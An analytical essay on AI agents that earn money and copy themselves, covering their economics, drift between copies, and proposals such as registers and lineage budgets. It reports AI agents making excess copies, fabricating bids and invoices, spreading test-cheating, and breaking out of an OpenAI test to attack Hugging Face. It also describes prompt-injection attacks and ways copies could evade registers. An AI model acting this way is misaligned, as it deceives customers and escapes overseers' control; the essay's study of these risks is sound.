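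Robin Hanson made this argument about human minds in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), long before AI agents existed. He imagined "uploads", computer models of particular people's brains that could do the same work as those people. In his example, an uploaded contract lawyer agrees to be copied if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If even a few lawyers reason this way, they will keep making copies until pay falls close to the lowest wage any of them will accept. Many other lawyers then lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of one person.

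In a later interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said this wage must cover the computer hardware, each trained copy's share of the cost of training a worker for the job, and whatever extra it takes to get two workers to compete. An AI agent that rents its model presumably pays part of the training cost through the price of each token.

Borrowing would speed up copying. In the example above, an agent that could borrow $600 would not have to wait twenty days, and its copy could repay the loan, ignoring interest, from its first twenty days of surplus. Hanson expected the upload population to grow as fast as people could arrange loans, build hardware and learn new jobs, and the economy could absorb the workers. He thought investors would look for people willing to work hard for little, since they were the most likely to repay. Selection would therefore be faster than if no one were seeking out such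 people. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would become a smaller share of the population, and so would those who copied themselves for its own sake, because they would waste money on copies that didn't earn back their cost.

According to Hanson, the population could stop growing when nobody able to make another copy thinks it is worth making at the going wage, or when a worker cannot live on less. An AI agent has no standard of living to defend, so its running cost is the only floor unless its founder sets a higher one. For example, a founder might tell copies not to multiply when the surplus is below $10 a day. A lineage that had the market to itself would then stop at 20,000 copies, but a rival lineage without that rule could add another 10,000 and eliminate the surplus for everyone.

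The same problem affects any attempt to keep prices up. The copies' combined earnings peak when there are 15,000 of them, but each copy then still has $15 a day to spend on multiplying, and most of the resulting loss falls on the others. Hanson suggested that some families of copies might decide centrally how many to make, but that requires the family to obey and rivals to cooperate. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by letting them run businesses, ran a simulation in which three models operated competing vending machines and could email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

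People doing the same work would face the same falling price. Someone earning $120 a day from those ten jobs would get $90 once the copies had filled the market, and $60 after running costs fell. Qu and colleagues expect the most pressure on junior and mid-level freelance programmers, whose tasks are modular and easy to check. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to AI that can do all human work. If something essential to production remains scarce, wages could fall until they barely cover the cost of sustaining labour, and sustaining an AI may cost less than feeding a person. Hanson was more optimistic because he expected total wealth to rise. People who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could get richer without working, though he admitted that many might not own enough. He preferred taxing copies to banning them.

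### Who controls the money

A developer's control over the copies depends partly on who holds their earnings. Qu and colleagues compare three arrangements.

With independent wallets, each copy keeps whatever it earns. The developer gets nothing and cannot stop a copy by cutting off its money.

When copies share a wallet, they all pay into one fund and cover their costs from it. The developer can stop them from running or multiplying by withdrawing the money, at least until they find another source. But one copy's mistake can also hurt all the others. Qu and colleagues note that attackers can trick AI agents into transferring money by planting instructions in what the agents read, and one such trick might empty the whole fund.

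In the third arrangement, each copy has a private wallet. When the balance passes a set level, the copy sends a fraction of the excess to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. The developer makes money, much as a franchisor does from royalties, but cannot stop a copy by emptying the shared wallet, because the copy pays its bills from its private one.

A tax also slows growth. If the developer takes half of the $30 surplus, T doubles to forty days, and the lineage has 512 copies after 360 days instead of 262,144. A copy that stopped paying would multiply twice as fast as its taxed relatives, so selection would favour evasion. Once the market is full, there is no surplus left to tax. A developer who wants a lasting income therefore has to limit the number of copies, and private wallets make that hard.

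Qu and colleagues expect developers to choose shared wallets or the tax first, because both make them money. They add that some people may release agents with independent wallets as an experiment. In all three cases, controlling the money can at most stop a copy and can't correct its instructions.

### Automaton

On 17 February 2026, according to CryptoRank, Sigil Wen announced Conway Research's *Automaton*, which he called the first AI able to cover its own expenses, improve itself and make copies with no person involved. Anyone can download and run the program. When it first starts, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet and begins to follow a "genesis prompt" from its creator. A successful agent can then copy itself by renting a new server, putting money in a new wallet, writing a genesis prompt for the copy and starting it.

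Conway Research's basic rule for an agent is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." As the agent's balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. When the balance is critically low, it does as little as possible while "seeking any path to revenue". It stops when the balance reaches zero.

Every copy also inherits a constitution of three laws, which it is not supposed to be able to edit. The first forbids harming or deceiving people and takes priority over the agent's survival, and the second requires the agent to earn its living through honest work. These rules are sensible, but an agent has the most to gain from breaking them when it is close to running out of money, and by then it is using a cheaper and probably less capable model to judge what counts as harm. The code is also public, so anyone can delete the constitution before launching an Automaton.

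Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Wen, "Bro, this is wrong." According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, his main objection was that such agents lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. He argued that the longer an AI acts before people can react to the results, the more likely it is to pursue the wrong goal. He also doubted that the agents were sovereign, since they depend on a few companies' models.

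The first objection is a good one. Automaton gets feedback from its customers, but a payment shows only that someone wanted the product, and people also pay for spam and fake reviews. The second objection makes the first less urgent, because Anthropic or OpenAI can still cut off an agent that needs Claude or GPT to think. Conway Research can cut agents off too, since they run on its cloud service. But it gets paid for their computing power whether or not they break even, so it has little reason to discourage unprofitable copies.

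Other projects had already tried parts of this. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a case study of Spore.fun, where AI agents reproduce and compete with one another. Qu and colleagues found that most such agents relied on a single source of income, typically issuing "meme coins", cryptocurrencies based on jokes. This is weak evidence of earning power, because a meme coin's price depends on speculators' interest and can collapse if they lose interest. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues still wrote of "the current absence of fully self-sovereign agents".

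### What AI agents earn when someone else finds the work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept each result in place of the professional's work. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026.

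These results allow a rough check of the break-even condition. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* values the 240 projects at more than $140,000, or about $583 each. If clients paid in full for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, an agent's expected revenue per project would be its pass rate times $583. The testers capped how much each model could spend on a project.

| Model | Pass rate | Expected revenue per project | Spending cap per project |
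|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $48 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $37 | $50 |

All three models would lose money if they spent up to the cap on every project. But the testers set the caps high enough that most projects would finish below them, so some of the models may already cover their inference costs. Opus 4.8 comes closest to breaking even at the cap, although Fable 5 passes almost twice as often. An agent that pays for its own inference might therefore do better with a cheaper, less capable model.

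The calculation also relies on two favorable assumptions, that the agent passes cheap and expensive projects at the same rate and that clients keep hiring it. An agent whose work was rejected five times out of six would soon have a bad reputation. It would probably have to turn down most projects and take only the kinds it does well, though it might still earn enough that way. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time.

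Qu and colleagues became less confident about the evidence between the March and April versions of their paper. In March, they wrote that benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, showed agents earning enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks. In April, they dropped this claim and emphasised the 2.5 percent pass rate. The July results support the March claim better than the results available in March did.

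Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests whether an AI agent can run a simulated vending machine business for a year. In the competition where GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own minimum price, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) calls a record. Claude also fabricated supplier bids. For a single-player version of the test, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Competition lowers prices, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that AI agents have a lot of room to improve.

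Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's offices. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claude into discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end of the second phase, after newer models took over and the researchers gave the agent better tools. One of the most useful changes was making it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped less. The second agent cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

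This is the best evidence that an AI agent can run a real business without steady losses. But people stocked the fridges and got the agent out of trouble, and the customers were mostly colleagues who passed the shop every day. An agent working alone would have to pay for that help and find its own customers.

### What they earn when they have to find customers

AI agents have done much worse when they had to find customers themselves. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a test in which the model took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours and was told to grow the business. It made some legitimate improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach users. The app went from 61 users to 66, brought in no new revenue and lost $447.

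Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the experiment with seven models, giving each a computer, $300 and three days. None earned anything. Together they used about $2,800 of inference, or roughly $133 a day each, even though almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately voided the invoices.

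Andon Labs began a larger test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and could not send unsolicited messages. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business. It made no sales, but spent only $65 on advertising for each business. Among the other models' businesses, Rescheck Desk made four sales and lost $134, and Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503.

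Many businesses that people start would also be losing money after 77 hours. A café in Stockholm, where a Gemini-based agent gave orders to human staff, ran for longer. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café took in $5,700 in about its first month and spent more than $16,000, including one-off setup costs and 3,000 rubber gloves. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that a shop run by Andon Labs' software was also losing money fast.

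Finding customers currently seems to be a bigger obstacle than doing the work. That obstacle may not protect anyone for long, because a founder needs only one line of business where customers are easy to reach. Qu and colleagues cite an agent whose builder said it had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, roughly ten cents a post. They also cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent that could publish at that rate on that budget would break even until competition from other agents reduced its earnings.

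An AI agent can also avoid having to break even by using computing power that it does not pay for. In November 2024 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents multiply outside human control. In May 2026 it reported on whether AI agents could start unauthorised "rogue deployments" inside the companies that build them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an agent might take extra computing power because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means available. An agent hidden on its developer's machines would need no customers, because the developer would be paying for every copy.

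## How copied AI agents depart from their instructions

A lineage of AI agents can drift even when every copy has the same weights, because the weights determine only part of an agent's behaviour. The rest depends on its agent files and on whatever it reads while it works, and both can change every day. Errors in copying the weights are rare, even across a terabyte, and a checksum will catch them.

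An agent can depart from its founding rules in at least five ways, even if it was copied without error. It can rewrite its own instructions and memory, or run on a different model from the one its founder chose. It can meet circumstances the founder did not plan for. It can misread a goal passed on by another agent, and it can pick up habits from the agents it works with.

### Memories and instructions that agents write

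Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested whether an agent's memory of past successes can lead it to act wrongly. They gave eleven models forty cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case listed past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. For example, if refunds had received good feedback, an agent might offer an unauthorised one.

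Without these memories, ten of the eleven models gave no unsafe answers in customer service, and the other gave them 10 percent of the time. With the memories, ten of the eleven gave unsafe answers at least 90 percent of the time, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave none in any of the four fields. A warning in the prompt cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from 100 percent to zero, but left them at 100 percent in customer service. The samples were small and another AI model judged the answers, but the jump in customer service is too large to be due to chance. A copy that inherited such a memory would start work with the bad lesson, though Liu and colleagues did not test copies.

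Agents can rewrite their own instructions without getting worse. In a 48-hour experiment, Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents read and post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each OpenClaw agent keeps its core instructions in a "SOUL" file that it can edit. Agents running on the model MiniMax-M2.1 were especially active in rewriting theirs, while agents whose files stressed security from the start mostly left them unchanged. The researchers then gave one MiniMax agent's rewritten file to agents on four models and tested them with thirty attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages.

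| Model | Successful attacks, original file | Successful attacks, rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

This looks like mildly beneficial drift, although two of the four improvements amount to a single attack. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the many Moltbook posts about security, so a forum with different posts might have had the opposite effect.

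The choice of model mattered more than the rewriting. With the same rewritten file, no attack succeeded against MiniMax-M2.1, but a third succeeded against Qwen3-32B. Owners may switch models to save money, and an Automaton does so by itself when its balance falls. *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes OurArk, a system that treats the model as an outside service, separate from the files that hold an agent's identity, memory and code. To create a descendant, OurArk copies those files, adds a new mission, records the parent and runs the inherited tests. The tests can catch a broken file, but switching models leaves the files unchanged, so comparing them with the ancestor's would not reveal the switch.

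### Making more copies than the job needs

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents ordinary operational jobs and counted how many copies each agent made of itself without being told to. They tested 21 models, counting some twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster (a group of computers that share work), where it could start more copies of itself.

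In one test, the service was overloaded and the agent had to restore it to a healthy state. Three copies were enough to do this. In the other, an automated process kept shutting down the agent's copies to free up resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Each model did each test ten times. The table shows how often some models made more copies than the job required.

| Model | Overloaded service | Shrinking service |
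|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looked safe and Qwen2.5-72B looked reckless in the first test, but the second test suggested the reverse, even though neither model's weights had changed. A founder who ran only one test could therefore misjudge both models. With only ten trials, a behavior that never appeared could still occur up to about 30 percent of the time, but that uncertainty cannot explain a change from 0 to 90 percent.

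Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled copying, but this is true only if making too many copies once is enough to count. In the overload test, 14 of the 21 agents made too many copies at least once, but only 7 did so in at least half of their trials. In the other test, 11 did so at least once, and only 8 in at least half of their trials.

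The instructions also set no limit on copies. An agent that made ten copies when three would do used bad judgement but broke no rule. In the second test, the agent had orders to keep the service running despite the cuts, and the researchers counted the task as complete only if it set up a new group of copies outside the one being shut down. These results are therefore weak evidence that agents want to survive, and better evidence that they go too far in pursuing a goal when their instructions set no limits.

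Zhang and colleagues repeated the overload test with four models after forbidding them to use any of the cluster's resources. The share of trials in which o4-mini copied itself fell from 90 to 20 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself altogether. Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning, still copied itself in 90 percent of trials. The researchers write that the Claude models stopped replicating entirely, but their figures show Claude Sonnet 4 still copying itself in every trial, though never more than necessary. When they added a threat of shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. They call this concerning, but one extra trial could easily be chance.

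The February 2026 report by Liu and colleagues presents the shrinking-service test as a new experiment, but it isn't independent confirmation, because several of the same researchers worked on both papers and the figures for all 21 models are identical. Every model in that test dates from mid-2025 or earlier. The researchers didn't test whether the copies would make too many copies in turn, so the results cover only one generation.

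### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. Each agent had to write a program, and one of the tests used to check it expected a wrong answer. Agents could honestly fail that test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code specifically to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

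Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed everyone's code and marked it "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and had the same rule against cheating.

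Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to learn from an accepted cheat that cheating is allowed and how to do it, while a rejected cheat still shows them how.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but to only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record.

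Agents passed the habit of cheating only weakly to their successors. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Cheating therefore spread more easily between agents working side by side than from an agent to its replacement. A copy given the whole conversation would presumably inherit more of the habit.

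Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other tasks or versions, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. People started every agent, so the results concern groups of agents rather than lineages.

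### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents broke its rules without anyone planting a cheater. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents can break into software through known flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages where others could read them. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

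Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the automated scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify any answer not obtained in the intended way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

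OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had. Their mistake spread through delegation. The agent that started the board told a newcomer that the scorer was strict about how agents got their answers. The newcomer accepted this and became a leading coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts to still others. Each agent could follow its assignment correctly even though the problem it was working on did not exist. When METR sampled thirty agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

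METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Around 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked entries, which all appeared to be small tests of a method for fooling the scorer.

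The investigation was unusually well informed but limited. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse them. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had launched all the agents, so they were not a lineage, although the coordinator took over research notes from the agent that started the board.

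### Change across generations

Hintze and Pilgrim and colleagues studied true lineages, though neither study required the copies to find their own resources outside the laboratory.

Hintze's models were tiny, and each trained its own successor from a text that it wrote out. In one experiment, a population of 100 began with a model that made an exact copy of its text only 5.5 percent of the time. Models that used less computation for training could have more offspring, but only offspring that worked could reproduce. After 16 generations, the average rate of exact copying had risen to 92 percent. In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents by copying speed alone. A variant that barely trained its successors soon produced almost the whole next generation, and the population died out because none of those offspring could reproduce.

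Hintze also followed single lines of descent to see what happened to content that did not affect survival. One model's text included 100 facts, such as the capital of France, but Hintze selected successors only for copying accurately and with few resources. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of the facts, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions about them correctly. In another lineage, Hintze selected for skill at a simple game of catching falling blocks. The models played perfectly after 107 steps, but errors in other parts of the text had doubled the resources needed to make a copy.

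A founding rule that does not help an agent survive is in the same position as those facts, and one that hinders survival will disappear faster. This happened to accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, because accurate agents tended to use more tokens (the correlation was 0.82). The change is visible in the surviving prompts, which included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

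### Whether competition favours selfish AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection of this kind could make the most influential AI agents selfish. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that altruism arises only in limited conditions that AI development does not provide. He also argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise apply.

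*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. A system can have such traits without wanting anything for itself. One of the paper's examples is a system that helps people build more intelligent AI that is harder to understand. By this definition, the agents that sacrificed their own scores in July were still behaving selfishly, because they were helping other AI agents escape human control of the test.

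The argument assumes that many developers produce varied systems, that successful ones spread, and that competition is strong enough to override people's preferences. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this. Boudry challenges the last assumption, objecting that people still decide which AI systems get copied. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, harmful behaviour spread without any agent intending it, which supports the argument in one respect. But the researchers chose a payment rule that ignored wrong answers, and a customer who checked the sums would have stopped paying.

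Ely and Szentes ask whether such customers are enough. In their model, people own the firms, use machines to produce goods and decide how much electricity each machine gets. They do not compete with the machines and can always unplug one. Even so, machines altered to make slightly too many new machines will spread unless buyers can read the software perfectly, because as an alteration gets smaller, the market's penalty for it shrinks faster than its reproductive advantage.

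A simplified formula, which is not the one in their paper, illustrates this. Suppose an alteration lets a machine make a fraction ε more copies per generation, while the market's penalty reduces its copying by kε², where k is larger when buyers are better informed. The net advantage is

ε − kε²

This is positive whenever ε is less than 1/k. Alterations spread if they are below 5 percent when k = 20, and below 0.1 percent when k = 1,000. Better information slows the spread but never closes the gap completely. The fastest-spreading alteration doubles its numbers relative to normal machines every 56 generations when k = 20 and about every 2,800 when k = 1,000. Ely and Szentes show which outcome is stable but not how long it takes to reach, so a founder might have time to intervene.

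Their argument also depends on changes being small. Many of the departures researchers have measured in AI agents were large. In customer service, for example, unsafe answers rose from almost none to at least 90 percent. A customer would notice that far sooner than a slight change in software. The theorem is more worrying for changes that seem too minor to report.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers systems that design their own successors. In this model, a system's long-run success depends on how well its descendants reproduce over many generations. A lineage that averages 3 offspring per member in one generation and 0.3 in the next shrinks by 10 percent every two generations, while one with a steady average of 1.1 grows by 21 percent over the same period. If being useful and deceiving people both help a system reproduce, the model predicts that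 its descendants will become better at both.

The paper therefore suggests letting systems reproduce based on how well they perform a well-defined computational task, rather than on how humans judge them. This would remove the reward for flattering a human judge, but the task must also measure the right thing. Vaid's programming tests were well defined and needed no human judgement, but each set contained one wrong answer, and the only agents that passed every test were the ones that cheated.

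## Limits set before an AI agent copies itself

Zhang and colleagues found that telling an AI agent not to copy itself does not reliably stop it. A firmer limit must be one the agent cannot override, such as a bank's refusal to pay. It must also be in place before the first copy starts, because a lineage that doubles quickly may be very large by the time anyone notices a mistake.

### Permission and registration

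*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register in which every AI agent has an entry tied to the person or company responsible for it. Machine-readable legal documents attached to the entry set out what the agent may do. Software called a legal interlock checks each significant act against those documents before it happens, and can allow it, deny it or escalate it to the responsible person.

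Copying is one of the acts the interlock checks. The responsible person decides in advance whether the agent may copy itself and for what purpose, how many copies and generations it may produce, and which models and hosts the copies may use. If a proposed copy fits these rules, it gets a "child entry" under its parent's entry. It also gets a credential, a kind of digital pass, whose limits cannot exceed the parent's. The interlock will not relay transactions for a copy that has no entry.

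The responsible person can also run out of attention. If every copy escalates one decision a day, someone who can handle fifty a day falls behind after six doublings, when there are 64 copies. Blycha and colleagues would therefore cap escalations for the whole collection of agents as well as for each one. Above that cap, the interlock restricts what the collection may do or suspends copying until the person catches up. No agent may approve a request from a copy it made.

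A register has to offer a benefit, as the New South Wales grazing licence did by making the squatters' occupation of land lawful. Blycha and colleagues rely on banks, airlines and other businesses refusing to deal with unregistered agents. They also describe a rival scheme by Kevin Werbach, which would give legal protections to people who register their agents and require a bond at the highest of three tiers.

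An agent might evade such a system by under-reporting, as 7-Eleven store owners in Australia did with their payroll software. An interlock can check only the copies that an agent declares or whose activity the interlock can detect. An agent could send its files to another server without declaring a copy. The register would then omit that copy, although the interlock might flag the unfamiliar connection and the copy would still need a source of computing power.

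Blycha and colleagues expect the reduction in harm to be proportional to the share of agents on the register. That may be true at any one moment, but the share can change quickly. Suppose 99,000 agents are registered and that number stays fixed, while 1,000 unregistered agents double in number every twenty days. The unregistered agents would be the majority in less than twenty weeks. This strengthens Blycha and colleagues' case for registering agents from the start. They add that a later register would have no record of who created the earlier agents.

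The scheme is still a design, and the simulations meant to compare versions of it have not yet been run. A government could run the register itself or accredit a private one. A private registry that charged for each entry would have the same incentive to approve too many copies that a franchisor has to sell too many outlets.

### Algorithmic Corporations

A register can identify the person responsible for a copy, but that person may have had no practical way to prevent the harm it caused. For such cases, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose in *How to Count AIs* a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The owners would have to disclose their identities and would normally risk only their investment.

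Any agent that holds the A-corp's main cryptographic key can act for it and can issue tokens that give other agents narrower powers. In one example, an agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. One copy's token might let it inspect network settings, while another's might let it spend up to $100. A public register would list the keys and their limits, so that a bank's computer could check a token in a fraction of a second. The law would treat anything an agent did under the A-corp's identity as the A-corp's own act, so it could not escape liability by blaming a rogue copy.

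The A-corp owns property partly so that courts have something to take. A trading company's employee could lose his wages and his job, but an AI agent without property has nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues assume only that capable agents act in ways that tend to achieve their goals, and that they need money and computing power to do so. The agents need not fear punishment. Under these assumptions, an A-corp's managers would avoid fines and check a copy carefully before trusting it with a powerful key. A-corps that trusted the wrong copies would tend to run out of money and disappear.

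This process might produce A-corps with consistent goals, but not necessarily the founder's goals. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to generally match those of the AI agents at the top. Selection would remove the managers who lost money, and those managers might be the ones most faithful to the founder, like the accurate agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market.

Limited liability also weakens deterrence. An A-corp with $1,000 that could steal $50,000 and hide it would profit even if it were certain to lose the $1,000. Arbel and colleagues expect cautious customers to avoid A-corps that could not pay for the damage they might do, but note that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no such choice. Arbel and colleagues would consider making owners liable for more if experience showed this was necessary.

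The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban algorithms from running businesses, arguing that such businesses would be useful mostly for crime. He also suggests that they might move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require registration at points that are hard to avoid, such as access to American markets or to computing power. Their answer is reasonable for an A-corp that wants American customers, but less so for an agent that needs only a server and a cryptocurrency wallet.

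Property would also help a lineage grow. An agent with its own income can pay for copies without asking its founder, and wealth can buy influence over the rules, as it did for the squatters who eventually won recognition of their claims. Arbel and colleagues list "AI oligarchy" among the objections to their proposal. Another objection is the "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until it can do something so damaging that no later penalty matters.

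No American state has created an A-corp. Wyoming and Tennessee come closest, with laws that recognise organisations governed by software. But those organisations often use blockchain systems built for anonymity, whereas an A-corp would publicly link AI agents to known human owners.

### Hosting, models, payments and identity checks

A founder or a government can also limit copying by controlling what a copy needs from others, much as a supplier can limit a replicating machine that cannot make all its own parts.

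| What a copy needs | Who can refuse | How the copy might avoid a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A computer to run on | hosting companies | find a host that asks no questions, or break into a machine |
| A model | companies that sell access to theirs | run an open-weight model |
| A way to pay | banks and card companies | use cryptocurrency |
| Proof of identity | any of these companies | use its owner's accounts, or avoid companies that ask |

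The identity check in *RepliBench* stopped every model, but that was in early 2025, and newer models may do better.

A model provider cannot refuse to serve a copy that runs on an open-weight model. Zhou and Freeman note that a copy could take its weights along or download them again from a public hub. If the hub blocked the download, copies that already had the weights could keep running. Developers could train their models to identify themselves when they trade, but users can undo such training once they have the weights. Arbel and colleagues cite a modified version of an OpenAI open-weight model from which users had removed most of the safeguards.

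A host that accepts cryptocurrency can rent a server to a customer whom no bank has checked or had the chance to refuse. Some hosts would presumably prefer this. Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to choose "comfortable ignorance" unless the law makes them check, since checking costs money and drives customers away. They would therefore require AI agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them.

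Incomplete checks can still slow a lineage by raising its costs. The invented agent earns $120 a day and spends $90, including $5 on its server. If the only hosts willing to take unidentified copies charge four times the normal price, its surplus falls from $30 to $15 a day. Its next copy also costs more to support until that copy finds customers, so the wait between copies rises from 20 days to 46. If the price of running its model then rose by a quarter, the agent would have no surplus to pay for another copy.

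A copy that runs an open-weight model on a computer it has broken into buys neither hosting nor model access, so these price increases do not affect it. Blycha and colleagues accept that their scheme would not prevent this. The scheme would only make it harder for such a copy to get money, data or more computing power from businesses that check.

One proposal for vehicles, drones and other devices is to store the credential in a dedicated chip. An AI agent that took over the device could not extract the credential for use elsewhere, or make the device do anything important that its rules forbade. The agent could still use the device's processor to run a model. The many devices without such a chip would have no protection.

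### A budget for the whole lineage

A spending limit on each agent does little to restrain total spending once the agent can copy itself. If each agent may spend $100 a day, the total allowed for the lineage, meaning the original agent and all its copies, doubles whenever the number of agents doubles. If the limit applies to the whole lineage, the total stays the same and each agent's share shrinks as copies are added.

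| Doublings | Copies | Daily total with a cap of $100 per agent | Each copy's share of a $100 cap for the lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | 8 | $800 | $12.50 |
| 7 | 128 | $12,800 | 78 cents |
| 10 | 1,024 | $102,400 | 10 cents |

The lineage cap limits the number of copies as well as their total spending. If each copy costs $90 a day to run, a lineage capped at $100 a day can run only one. If the cost fell to $1, the same cap would allow a hundred. The founder would therefore have to lower the cap as computing became cheaper to keep the same limit on copies.

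A rule that no copy may have more power than its parent does not limit the combined power of the lineage. If a parent has a $100 spending limit and every copy gets the same limit, a lineage of 1,024 agents could still spend $102,400. Blycha and colleagues therefore add ceilings for the collection as a whole. An A-corp has a looser limit of this kind, because its agents together cannot spend more than it owns or can borrow.

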